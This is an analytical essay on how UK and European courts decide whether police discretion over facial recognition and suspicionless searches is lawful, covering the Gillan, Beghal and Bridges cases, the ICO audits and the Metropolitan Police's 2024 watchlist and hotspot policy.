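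The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has audited police use of facial recognition. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) described audits at Essex and Leicestershire. Essex Police had identified possible accuracy and bias problems and paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived. Leicestershire was not using live cameras, so the auditors examined its retrospective searches, in which officers compare an image with an existing database. The ICO also recommends that every force routinely test for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. In December 2025 the Home Office had identified historic bias in the algorithm that police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database.

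Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* (2026) reports the ICO's wider findings of 18 August, which came from audits of five forces and included 107 recommendations. The forces met the expected standards in some areas, but compliance was inconsistent. They needed clearer senior oversight and better training, and some staff did not understand their responsibilities well enough. Forces also had to keep better records of the personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. The figure of 107 overstates the number of breaches, because the recommendations covered good practice as well as legal compliance. Five forces are also a small sample.

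Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, adds that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. This may be because live use has attracted the court cases and the detailed published policies, while officers run retrospective searches out of public view. However, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has also seen differences between forces in live use, which he cited in his November statement as a reason for national standards.

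Poor record-keeping matters most for the duties described here. A court can hold a police force to its policy only if somebody can establish what the officers did. If the council's system logs the flag and the stopped payment but not the name of the reviewer, nobody, including the council, can later show whether the review happened.

The forces accepted all 107 recommendations, some only in part, which they could do because recommendations do not bind them. The ICO has stronger powers. In October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a retail crime reporting platform, according to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026). A force that disobeys an enforcement notice risks a fine.

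The Home Office wants its planned watchdog to be able to seek a court injunction, in extreme cases, to stop a force using the technology. It also says all forces "must abide by" the rules in its planned police code. This wording is stronger than that of section 33, which only requires a force to have regard to the existing code. Whether the new code binds forces more tightly will depend on which phrase the Act uses.

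## How courts decide that discretion is too wide

Officials can comply fully with a binding code and still choose their targets freely. In 2003, police in London who searched people under anti-terrorism law had to follow a public code. It covered what to tell the person, which clothes to ask them to remove and what to record afterwards, but contained almost nothing on whom to search.

Courts look for gaps like this one when they apply the foreseeability part of the legality test. Judges do not always take the matter in the same order, but their reasoning in the leading cases amounts to five steps:

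1. Identify the choice that the law leaves to the official: whether to use the power at all, when, where and against whom.
2. Find the rule that governs that choice, whether in an Act, a code or a published policy.
3. Ask whether the outcome still depends on the official's will after the official has applied the rule.
4. Adjust the precision required to the seriousness of the intrusion.
5. Count the safeguards against misuse, such as time limits, records and independent review, and check that they work.

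For the council that uses software to flag benefit fraud, the first step identifies more choices than its staff might expect. The software scores the claimants, but a manager decides whose records it processes and sets the score threshold for a flag. If the manager can lower the threshold just to give the team something to do, the flags still depend on the manager's will, however consistently the software applies the threshold.

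### Searches without suspicion

On 9 September 2003, police used section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to stop and search people during protests at an arms fair in London's Docklands. Officers stopped Kevin Gillan as he cycled to the demonstration, searched him and seized printouts about the protest. Later that day an officer searched Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had shown her press cards, and told her to stop filming. The officers found nothing incriminating on either of them.

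Under section 44, a senior officer could authorise searches in an area if he considered this "expedient for the prevention of acts of terrorism". The authorisation lapsed after 48 hours unless the Home Secretary confirmed it. Any constable in uniform could then stop people in the area and search them for articles that terrorists could use, even without grounds for suspecting that they had any. The police did not publish the authorisations. During the case it emerged that authorisations had covered the whole of London continuously since February 2001, each for the maximum 28 days.

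Gillan and Quinton lost unanimously in the House of Lords in 2006. Lord Bingham, whose definition of arbitrariness comes from this case, listed eleven constraints on the stop-and-search power, including the rank of the authorising officer, the 28-day limit, the Home Secretary's confirmation, annual reports to Parliament and the possibility of suing an officer who misused the power. He thought it would be futile for constables to search people who were obviously not terrorists. In his view, Parliament had dropped the requirement of suspicion so that a constable who did suspect somebody would not hold back for fear of being unable to show reasonable grounds.

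Lord Brown rejected a rule that would remove discretion by having the police search everyone entering an Underground station, or every tenth person. Nobody would then depend on an officer's whim, but he thought the rule would be unworkable and would make officers waste time on people who seemed harmless. For him, the power was valuable because it let trained officers use their intuition. Much police work does depend on such judgement, and a court that always insisted on a mechanical rule would prevent a good deal of sensible policing.

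In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights examined what the same constraints had prevented. "Expedient" meant no more than helpful, so nobody had to consider whether the searches were necessary. The Home Secretary had apparently never refused or shortened an authorisation. The police had renewed authorisations for years despite the time limit, and a single authorisation had covered Greater London despite the limit on area. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of the legislation, had written in every report since May 2006 that the police could use the power less, but he could not cancel an authorisation.

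The Strasbourg judges were even more concerned about the constable's choice of whom to stop, which rested on a hunch. The requirement to look for articles that terrorists could use narrowed that choice very little, because many people carry such things every day. Suing the police was also a weak safeguard, because it is hard to prove that an officer misused a power that can be used without a reason. Gillan and Quinton had already brought such a claim in the County Court and lost.

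The court also relied on the number of searches, which was 33,177 in 2004/5, 44,545 in 2005/6, about 37,000 in 2006/7 and 117,278 in 2007/8. The police searched black and Asian people disproportionately often, and Lord Carlile reported that officers had also stopped white people just to balance the figures. The court cited his remark that none of the searches had related to a terrorism offence. That remark seems too strong, since the Ministry of Justice recorded 105 terrorism-related arrests after section 44 searches in 2005/6. His later wording, that no search had led to a conviction for a terrorism offence, is safer.

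Figures like these may bear on proportionality, but they also show how little the rules determined the number of searches. Searches more than tripled between 2006/7 and 2007/8, mainly because the Metropolitan Police searched far more people after an attempted bombing in central London. The police needed no new rule or stronger justification to do this.

The English judges Holgate and Farbey have since read the Strasbourg ruling narrowly. In their view, the power failed because it was unfettered and so allowed constables to make arbitrary decisions, not simply because the rules did too little to narrow it. The Strasbourg judges did object to unfettered powers, but they concluded that these powers were not "sufficiently circumscribed" and lacked adequate safeguards, which sounds more like a matter of degree.

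Parliament repealed section 44 in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which also provided for the Surveillance Camera Code. Under the power that replaced it, a senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place.

### Knife searches and border stops

A power to search without suspicion can pass the legality test. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which the police use mainly to find knives. An officer had searched Mrs Roberts after she travelled on a London bus without paying, because he thought she was holding her bag suspiciously. Section 60, like section 44, did not require him to have grounds to suspect that she was carrying a weapon.

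The court held that the search was in accordance with the law. Holgate and Farbey list the constraints that persuaded it. The police could use the power only if they reasonably believed, on evidence, that it was necessary and proportionate to the danger. An authorisation covered a defined area for a limited period, and the police had to record the grounds for it. The officer also had to tell the person why he was searching them.

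Officers using section 44 also had to explain their powers and keep records, so these duties probably did not decide the case. The rules on time and place differed much more. Section 60 allowed searches only where police had evidence of danger in a particular area, whereas a general threat of terrorism had justified section 44 searches all over London for years. Tight rules on when and where officials may act can therefore make up for some freedom in choosing whom to target.

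Borders are a harder case, because the place is fixed and the power is permanent. Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 allows officers at ports and airports to question travellers, again without suspicion, to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. In January 2011 officers at East Midlands Airport stopped Sylvie Beghal, who had been visiting her husband in custody in France for terrorist offences. She refused to answer most of their questions until her lawyer arrived, and was convicted of failing to comply.

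The Supreme Court upheld Schedule 7 in *Beghal* in 2015, by four votes to one. Lord Hughes relied on the safeguards around the power. Only trained and accredited officers could use it, and only on people crossing the border. The length of questioning was limited, people could consult a solicitor, officers had to keep records, and the independent reviewer supervised the power continuously. He also warned that a regime can be so rigid that officials cannot avoid an unjustified interference with rights.

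In *Beghal v United Kingdom* (2019), the Strasbourg court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the authorities need to look for terrorists at borders, and that the power was not unlawful merely because officers could use it without suspicion. But officers could also question a traveller for up to nine hours and compel her to answer, with no right to have a lawyer present. Together, these features meant that the safeguards were inadequate. Judicial review did little to help, because officers did not need to have reasons, which made their decisions hard to challenge.

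The two courts disagree less than it seems, because the Strasbourg court considered only the rules in force when officers stopped Beghal. Parliament had since cut the maximum from nine hours to six and changed other parts of the scheme.

### Whether legality is all-or-nothing

In *Gallagher*, decided four weeks before the Strasbourg ruling in *Beghal*, Lord Sumption gave what is now the standard English account of the test. Lorraine Gallagher had convictions for not wearing a seat belt and for driving with children who were not wearing theirs. She applied for work with vulnerable adults. If an applicant had more than one conviction, the law required all of them to be disclosed, however old or minor the offences.

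According to UKSC Blog's *In Re an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review (Northern Ireland)* (2019), Lord Sumption held that the disclosure rules passed the legality test because they were mandatory and left no discretion. The rule on multiple convictions failed the proportionality test because it ignored the nature of the offences, how similar they were and how far apart in time they occurred.

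In paragraph 17 of his judgment, he said that the rule against powers whose scope is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it" also covers wording so vague that it has much the same effect. If officials can judge when, in what circumstances or against whom to use a power, some legal rule must set the principles on which they decide. But he said that legality is not a question of degree, so a court can decide "how much discretion is too much" only by applying a proportionality test.

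Courts have good reason to separate the two questions. If judges could strike down a power at the legality stage merely because it was wide, they would be making a policy decision without considering what the power achieves. Holgate and Farbey, following Lord Sumption, accept a broad discretion at this stage if principles in law or policy prevent officials from deciding as they please.

Lord Sumption's own test requires the power to be "sufficiently constrained", and sufficiency is normally a matter of degree. Suppose the council's policy allows staff to investigate only claimants whose declared income has changed by more than £2,000 in a year. The rule reduces 100,000 claimants to 5,000, but the team has time to investigate only 200, and the choice of those 200 depends on its will because nothing governs how it picks them. To decide whether the rule constrains the team sufficiently, a court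 would have to consider how much discretion remains.

Lord Kerr dissented in *Gallagher* because he thought the legality test also required safeguards that allow a proper assessment of proportionality. On his approach, the disclosure scheme in England and Wales failed because it could produce disproportionate results on a wide scale, with no adequate way to examine them. The majority's approach is tidier, since it is odd to say that a clear rule with no discretion is not law. But the Strasbourg court also looks for safeguards at the legality stage, as *Gillan and Quinton* and *Beghal* show, and this is hard to reconcile with a test that excludes questions of degree. A measure either passes or fails the legality test, but judges usually have to weigh matters of degree to decide which.

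### The more intrusive the act, the more precise the law

One of those matters is how serious the intrusion is. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that a more intrusive act needs a more precise and specific law to justify it. It placed live facial recognition somewhere on a spectrum between two cases about information held by the police, one decided in Strasbourg and the other in London.

*S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) concerned a highly intrusive power. S was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court later acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment charge against Michael Marper. The police kept the fingerprints, DNA profiles and cell samples of both, with no time limit. The Strasbourg court thought the power to keep such material for purposes related to preventing or detecting crime was worded very generally. It called for clear, detailed rules on how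 long the police could keep the material, when they must destroy it and who could have access to it.

In *Catt*, Lord Sumption accepted much more general rules for a police database that held mainly written notes of what a man had done at public demonstrations.

The scale also explains part of the disagreement about section 44, because the House of Lords and the European Court of Human Rights both considered how serious the searches were but reached different answers. Lord Bingham doubted whether an ordinary superficial search, like those at airports, interfered with private life at all. Lord Hope thought the intrusion was not very great, so he asked little of the rules. The European Court rejected the airport comparison because air passengers can leave private things at home or decide not to fly, while the police could search people in the street without warning and without giving them a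 choice. It added that a public search can be more intrusive because it may be humiliating.

A deployer can infer from the scale that software which analyses faces needs tighter rules than software which sorts parking complaints, but not how many more rules it needs or how detailed they must be. To work that out, the deployer has to compare its system with decided cases, few of which concern AI.

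*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) was the first Strasbourg judgment on facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him in the underground, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-person demonstration.

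Russian law allowed the authorities to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice". The Strasbourg court pointed out that this wording did not limit when they could use facial recognition, for what purposes, or which people they could look for. The government also identified no procedure for authorising its use and no independent supervision. The court considered detailed rules and strong safeguards essential for facial recognition, especially when used live.

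The court strongly doubted that Russian law met this standard, but did not decide the case on that basis. It found a violation because using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society. Similarly, in *S and Marper* it did not rule on the quality of the law and found indefinite retention disproportionate. The court's demands for precision in these two cases are therefore weaker authority than their wording suggests. *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), about an intelligence service's secret files, is stronger authority. As Holgate and Farbey explain, Romanian law failed the legality test there because it did not limit the kinds of information the service could record, whom it could watch and in what circumstances, or how long it could keep the files.

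### Vague wording with and without guidance

Two 2025 cases in the European Court of Human Rights show what can make up for a vaguely worded power. *A.R. v. the United Kingdom* concerned a taxi driver whom a jury had acquitted of raping a 17-year-old passenger. When he later applied for a job as a college lecturer, and then for a licence to drive a private hire car, the police described the allegation and the acquittal on the certificate that went with each application. The Police Act 1997 required them to include information that in the chief officer's opinion "might be relevant" and "ought to be included".

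English judges had examined whether the disclosure was proportionate, and A.R. had lost in three courts. The Strasbourg court first asked whether the police had too much discretion, and held unanimously that they did. The chief officer only had to think that the information might be relevant, not reasonably believe that it was. There was no statutory guidance at the time, and nothing suggested that the police's own framework of forms and advice was public. The code for employers did not mention acquittals.

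The British government argued that the general principles covered every kind of information, including acquittals. The judges disagreed, because disclosing an allegation that a jury has rejected raises particular questions about its reliability and the presumption of innocence. Without guidance on such questions, the officer who reviewed the disclosure in A.R.'s case reasoned that the allegation was probably true because A.R. had been charged. The High Court called this a false premise. The government has since issued statutory guidance, but the Strasbourg court did not assess it in detail.

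Emanuele Versaci had less success with a similar complaint. He ran a betting business for an Austrian bookmaker in San Luca, a small town in Calabria, and needed a licence from the head of the provincial police. The licence required "good character", and the police chief refused it mainly because officers had often found Versaci with people who had criminal records.

"Good character" is at least as vague as "might be relevant", and Italy's Constitutional Court said in 1993 that concepts like it could create complete uncertainty. But after the court recommended reform in 1996, the Interior Ministry published a circular listing circumstances that would justify refusing a licence. The administrative courts later also required the police to identify, from specific facts, a serious risk that the applicant would misuse the licence. In *Versaci v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights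 held that these clarifications made the law foreseeable enough and, by five votes to two, found no violation.

Published guidance on the point in dispute seems to be the main reason for the difference between the two cases. Versaci could read what would count against him, while A.R. could not find out how the police would treat an acquittal. Both men could go to court, so access to judges does not explain the difference, but the Italian judges could compare the refusal with published criteria.

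However, the safeguards in *Versaci* were not especially strong. Italy's highest administrative court had said it could overturn the police chief's assessment only if it was arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable, and the Strasbourg judges would have liked him to give more detailed reasons. They were probably more lenient because refusing a betting licence is a milder interference than telling an employer about a rape charge.

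Italy lost two more recent cases in which people had no adequate review. In one of them, *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law gave tax officials unfettered discretion over when and how far to look into people's bank accounts and transaction histories, and that nobody independent could effectively review their decisions afterwards. The court held that the access was not in accordance with the law, and told Italy to change its legislation and practice because the problem was systemic.

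In the other case, a parliamentary inquiry into the Mafia ordered a search of a Masonic association's premises and seized documents about its members. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), a bulletin from the association of the EU's highest administrative courts, the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber required a judge or another impartial body to review the search, before or after it took place. If the council's fraud software read claimants' bank records, the council would be in much the same position as the Italian tax authority. The council's rules would have to specify whose accounts staff could open, and someone independent would have to be able to check the staff's reasons.

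## The 2020 Bridges ruling against South Wales Police

In 2020 the Court of Appeal examined the use of live facial recognition in South Wales and found that the rules left officers largely free to decide whom to look for and where to put the cameras. The Italian tax rules had similar gaps.

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used it on about 50 occasions at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, believed the police had scanned his on two days.

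### Two days in Cardiff

On 21 December 2017 the police parked a marked van with cameras in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8am to 4pm. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019) describes three watchlists of 919 people in total. One person was suspected of a serious crime, 382 were wanted on warrants, and the other 536 were, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges said he was six to ten feet from the van and had seen no sign about the cameras before he got close to it.

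On 27 March 2018 the police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition in Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena. In previous years protesters had caused criminal damage there and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held 514 people: 347 wanted on warrants, 161 suspects, and six people arrested at the event the year before. The software correctly picked out one of the six, a woman with a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report. Officers told the commander she was there and did nothing more. Bridges was at a protest outside.

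Bridges was not on any of the lists. The system deleted the data of anyone it did not match to a list, so the force could not check whether it had scanned him. For the purposes of the case, the force accepted that it had recorded his image. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, supported his claim. He argued that the police had breached his right to private life, data protection law and the equality duty. He dropped a further argument about freedom of expression and assembly.

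### The police win, then lose

Haddon-Cave and Swift heard the case as a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges. Lawyers told them that no court in the world had considered the technology before. In September 2019 they dismissed the whole claim because they thought that data protection legislation, the Surveillance Camera Code and the force's own policies together limited the police enough. They considered it "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to define exactly which offences could put someone on a watchlist, or how sensitive the software should be.

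They also made some allowance for the trial, saying that the force might well improve its policies as it went along and that this did not show the existing policies were deficient. They expected judges to review the legal framework periodically as the technology developed.

Three appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision on legality in August 2020. The Court of Appeal found the remarks about future review "a little curious", because an interference is either in accordance with the law or it is not, and a trial of new technology needs a legal basis like any other interference. An AI system that an organisation calls a pilot must therefore meet the same legality test as any other. The judges also asked for more precise rules than for ordinary police photography, because the technology was new and automated and processed sensitive data about crowds of people of no interest to the police.

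### What each layer limited

The Data Protection Act 2018 limited the purposes for which the police could use face templates. The processing had to pass the strict necessity test and meet one of a list of further conditions, such as being necessary for a police function and for reasons of substantial public interest. The force also had to write a policy on how it handled sensitive data and assess the risks to people's rights in advance. These rules would stop an officer from using the cameras to find his sister's ex-boyfriend. They do much less to limit whom the police can look for in their work, because an officer can give a law enforcement reason for looking for almost anyone who interests the police.

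The 2013 version of the Surveillance Camera Code, to which police forces must have regard, contained 12 general principles for camera systems and a few paragraphs on facial recognition. Any use of facial recognition had to be clearly justified, proportionate and suitably validated, and a human had to intervene before any decision that adversely affected someone. Operators were also expected to have a clear policy on whose details went into the database, but the Code did not indicate what that policy should contain. The appeal judges pointed out that the Code, which already covered facial recognition, could also have covered watchlists and locations.

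That left the force's own policies, and its barrister took the court through them. Under the standard operating procedure, watchlists had to be necessary and proportionate, and before each deployment officers had to record their reasons for including people. A list could not exceed 2,000 images, a limit set by the software contract. False alerts were not to exceed one in 1,000, and children would not ordinarily be on a list. These rules governed the size and quality of a watchlist and the paperwork behind it, but no rule determined which reasons for including someone were good enough.

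According to the annex to *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the force also published the procedure only in November 2018, after both of the days in dispute, so Bridges could not have read it before he walked down Queen Street. The late publication alone might have decided the case for those two days, since a policy must be public to count as law, but the judges concentrated on what the documents contained.

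### Who and where

The judges found two "critical defects", which were called the "who question" and the "where question" at the hearing. The first concerned who officers could put on a watchlist. The force's privacy impact assessment listed people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective but held that the last could cover anyone of interest to the police.

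Somebody is wanted on a warrant because a court has issued one, and any officer who checks the record will find the same thing. But a person becomes someone "where intelligence is required" as soon as the police want to know more about them. The officer who wants the information also decides whether the person qualifies, so the category doesn't limit the officer. An officer who was curious about the protest outside the arena could have put Bridges on the watchlist.

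The judges were lenient about the term "vulnerable persons". A sergeant and a social worker might easily disagree about who is vulnerable, but they would be disagreeing about the person's circumstances, which a court can examine, and not about how interested the police were in that person.

The documents were also inconsistent. The force's later data protection impact assessment left out the intelligence category, although the watchlists in use drew on seven categories, including people of possible intelligence interest and people whose presence at an event caused concern. A member of the public who read both assessments could not have worked out who might be on a watchlist.

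The barrister could not point to anything that specified where the cameras could be used. The closest was a sentence in the data protection assessment about the force's use of them at "all event types", from music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described what the force had done without setting any requirement, and that the range had no apparent limits. A senior officer normally chose the location, but this did not help because his rank did not determine how he should choose. The rules on section 44 searches had the same weakness.

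As an example of a proper limit, the judges suggested that the police should need reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be at the location. They thought that a good rule on who could be on the list would often settle where the police could use the cameras too. This works better for short lists than for long ones. With 919 people on the list, including every suspect in the area, the police could expect to find one of them on almost any busy street in Cardiff.

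### What the court did not require

By the time of the appeal, both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the cameras and disputed only its limits. The court did not ask for a new Act of Parliament or a list of offences. It left open whether the limits should be in a national code or in each force's own policy, though it thought some consistency might be prudent. New policies could respect the principle of "neither confirm nor deny", so the police would not have to tell people whether they were on a watchlist.

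The Information Commissioner, who took part in the case, wanted the judges to follow an EU ruling on the mass storage of communications data, which required a court or independent body to review access in advance except in urgent cases. The judges refused because that ruling was mainly about proportionality, rested on specific EU legislation and concerned covert surveillance. Bridges's barrister also asked them to consider what would happen if all the country's CCTV cameras were connected to the software, letting the police follow a person from town to town, but they declined to rule on a hypothetical case.

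The ruling therefore protects forces only if their systems resemble the one in Cardiff. The judges gave most weight to the automatic deletion of unmatched faces, which they considered necessary for an adequate legal framework. A force that kept templates of those faces for a week could not confidently rely on the ruling. The judges also gave weight to openness. The police announced each deployment beforehand on Facebook and Twitter, and on the day they put up large notices about 100 metres from the cameras and handed out cards. Bridges said none of this reached him in time to avoid the cameras.

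### Proportionate for one man

The court did not need to consider proportionality after finding the interference unlawful, but did so because it had heard full argument. Bridges disputed only whether the police had struck a fair balance between his rights and the interests of the community. The judges held that the police had, because the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was negligible. Software had processed his face for a moment and discarded the result.

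Bridges's barrister argued that the court should count everyone who had walked past the cameras. The judges replied that Bridges had complained about the effect on himself, and that a very slight effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. If cameras lead large numbers of people to avoid a protest, the harm is the number who stay away, which cannot be measured by adding up negligible effects on individuals. The judges did accept that it may be right to count everyone affected when a claimant challenges a general policy. Their finding therefore covers only two deployments and one man, who had dropped his argument about freedom of assembly.

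### The impact assessment and the equality duty

Bridges also won on two other points, one of which concerned the force's data protection impact assessment. The force had assumed that it was not infringing the right to private life, so it had failed to assess the risks of leaving officers so much discretion.

The other point was the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Facial recognition software can make more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, and the force had never checked whether its own did. A police officer had studied 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias, even though 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Two women on the watchlists with unusually generic faces accounted for a number of the false alerts for women. But the officer did not know who had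 passed the cameras without triggering an alert, because the system had deleted their data. The judges valued this deletion as a safeguard, but it also removed the evidence needed to test for bias in the field.

The manufacturer would not release details of the faces used to train the software, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, because a public authority cannot delegate its public sector equality duty to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check every match was not enough, since people make mistakes in recognising faces too. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force had broken the duty by not finding out whether it was.

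### New rules from the police and the Home Office

The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and the police did not seek to appeal, according to the official press summary. The Home Office then revised the Surveillance Camera Code. Under a new paragraph in the *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (accessible version)* (2021), chief officers should publish the categories of people who may go on a watchlist and the criteria for when and where to use the cameras. They should also delete data immediately or almost immediately if it produces no alert, consider the equality duty, and set up a process for authorising deployments.

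The paragraph repeats the court's two questions and leaves each force to answer them. The ICO called it "a small addition" and reminded the government that the court had thought the Code could deal specifically with watchlists. The Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the Surveillance Code of Practice (accessible version)* states that the revised Code did not change how the police could use cameras and left the detail to the College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards for officers in England and Wales.

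The College published its guidance in March 2022. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) suggests categories that forces can adopt:

- people wanted by the courts
- people suspected of an offence, or whom police reasonably suspect of committing or being about to commit one
- people whose bail conditions or court orders bar them from the place
- missing people at increased risk of harm
- people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others
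- by exception, victims, people likely to have important information, and close associates of people in some of the other categories

The draft guidance required reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody on the watchlist would be at the location, as the judges had suggested. The College of Policing's *Where* (2022) also asks officers to take particular care near hospitals, schools, places of worship, polling stations and demonstrations. It does not ban deployments at these places, but if one is necessary, the authorising officer must look for ways to reduce the effect on people and weigh any remaining effect against the likely benefit.

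South Wales Police said the judgment had raised a "small number of policy areas" (Jacques, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, 2022). It resumed trials in Cardiff that spring, partly to test for bias. The cameras returned to regular use after a report found no risk of bias (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023). When the force announced deployments in Neath and Swansea for 19 March 2026, it said it was looking for suspects, wanted people and high-risk missing people (Wales247). The announcement did not mention a category for intelligence.

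Other forces have learned the lesson about paperwork. Gwent Police's *Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR) Legal Mandate*, which covers face matching on officers' phones, sets out the legal basis in tiers, with legislation at the top and the force's own policies, procedures and assessments below.

### Did the police mark their own homework?

Critics of the ruling complain that the police broke the rules by having too few of them, and then cured the breach by writing more. Liberty (2022) urged Parliament to reject the revised Code and ban the technology. It counted four passing references to facial recognition in the Code, and argued that neither House had ever properly scrutinised the cameras and that no Act mentioned them. (Liberty also wrote that the court had found the Code in breach of the legality test. In fact the judges found that the Code, the Act and the force's policies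 fell short together.)

The College's last category partly supports this criticism. Officers may now put someone on a watchlist who is not suspected of anything but may have useful information. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, thought the plan to look for potential witnesses "somewhat sinister". In *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing*, he warned that a badly drafted exception could become a catch-all. He pointed out that a witness is normally someone who has come forward, so the police already know who they are.

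The new category sets much stricter conditions than the old one did. The officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has important information, a specific intelligence case and a written explanation of why less intrusive methods would not be enough, and must persuade the officer who authorises the deployment. One of the College's examples is a knife attack in which the only footage shows the faces of bystanders but not of the attackers. A judge could check each of those conditions against the file, whereas the 2018 wording contained no conditions to check. The police can again put many of the people they had lost back on watchlists, but only under conditions that a court can enforce.

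This is a good answer on legality, but it does not meet Liberty's complaint about Parliament. The revised Code lay before both Houses for 40 days, and either could have blocked it. But its paragraph on watchlists did not name any categories of people, so members had no specific categories to object to.

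## The 2026 Thompson ruling in favour of the Metropolitan Police

The Metropolitan Police won on both grounds in the judgment that Holgate and Farbey gave on 21 April 2026. The policy they considered was only 19 months old because the force had rewritten its rules while a claim against it was pending, whereas South Wales Police rewrote its rules after losing in court.

### The stop at London Bridge

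On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson was leaving London Bridge station after a shift with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. Officers stopped him because police cameras had matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The police suspected the brother of seriously injuring Thompson himself.

The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch, they also checked him for scars and tattoos and kept him for over 20 minutes. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) gives the time as 30 minutes. A photograph of his passport on his phone eventually confirmed who he was.

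Silkie Carlo, the other claimant, saw it happen. She had earlier stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the police had announced they would use the cameras there.

The two began their case in May 2024, arguing that the policy then in force put too few limits on watchlists and locations. In June the force asked for a pause while it carried out a review. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024. The claimants withdrew their original grounds and challenged the new policy instead, and the force paid Thompson a settlement. No court has therefore decided whether the policy in force when officers stopped him was lawful.

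Big Brother Watch credits the litigation with the rewrite. The judges point out that by 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim began, the force had already decided to hold a review. That date was only three weeks after the stop.

### The policy of September 2024

Under the new policy, the force may use live facial recognition only if it meets all six of these conditions:

1. The deployment falls within one of three permitted "use cases".
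2. The watchlist follows the rules on who may be on it.
3. The images on the watchlist follow separate rules.
4. The location is a permitted one.
5. An authorising officer has decided that the deployment is proportionate.
6. The force meets the requirements on publicity.

The use case determines both the people and the places.

| Use case | When it applies | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
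|---|---|---|---|
| A: crime hotspot | A small area ranks in the top quarter of its command area for crime | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 m | People the local command unit reasonably suspects of the hotspot's main types of offence; people suspected of serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under court orders connected with those types of offence; offenders under public protection arrangements |
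| A: missing person hotspot | Intelligence or operational experience indicates that missing people are likely to be there | As above | All missing people the force is looking for |
| B: protective security | The force is protecting critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence indicates a likely threat to public safety | Within about 300 m of the boundary, or near the transport links | Nine categories, including people convicted of terrorism offences, people suspected of offences that threaten public safety, and people banned from the area |
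| C: specific intelligence | Intelligence indicates that an eligible person is likely to be at a particular place | That place | People suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing people, vulnerable people who need help, and some victims of serious crime |

Every category in the policy is narrower than the "other persons where intelligence is required" in the South Wales documents. The policy also has no category for possible witnesses or associates of suspects, though the College of Policing allows both by exception. The force may still list a victim of serious crime if it has intelligence about where the person is likely to be and needs to find them for an investigation or for their own safety, so Big Brother Watch is only partly right that the rewrite also removed "victims".

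The judges thought nobody could challenge the categories in use cases B and C as unforeseeable. That seems too quick for use case B, which covers people the police want to question under Schedule 7, the border power in *Beghal*. Officers can use that power without suspecting anyone of anything, so being "sought for examination" may mean little more than that an officer wants to talk to the person. The policy does limit this category by place, because the police must put the cameras somewhere the law allows such questioning.

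### How much of London is a hotspot

The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots. The policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate "and/or" the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter for the local command area. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the force, told the court that the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with sides of 200 metres. Each hexagon covers about 0.104 square kilometres and London covers roughly 1,570, so the grid has about 15,000 hexagons.

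If a command area has 1,000 hexagons ranked by crime rate, the top quarter, or 250 hexagons, are hotspots however much crime the area has. A hexagon with 12 crimes in three years might qualify in a quiet area, even though one with 300 might not in a busy area. If crime halved everywhere, the same hexagons would still be hotspots.

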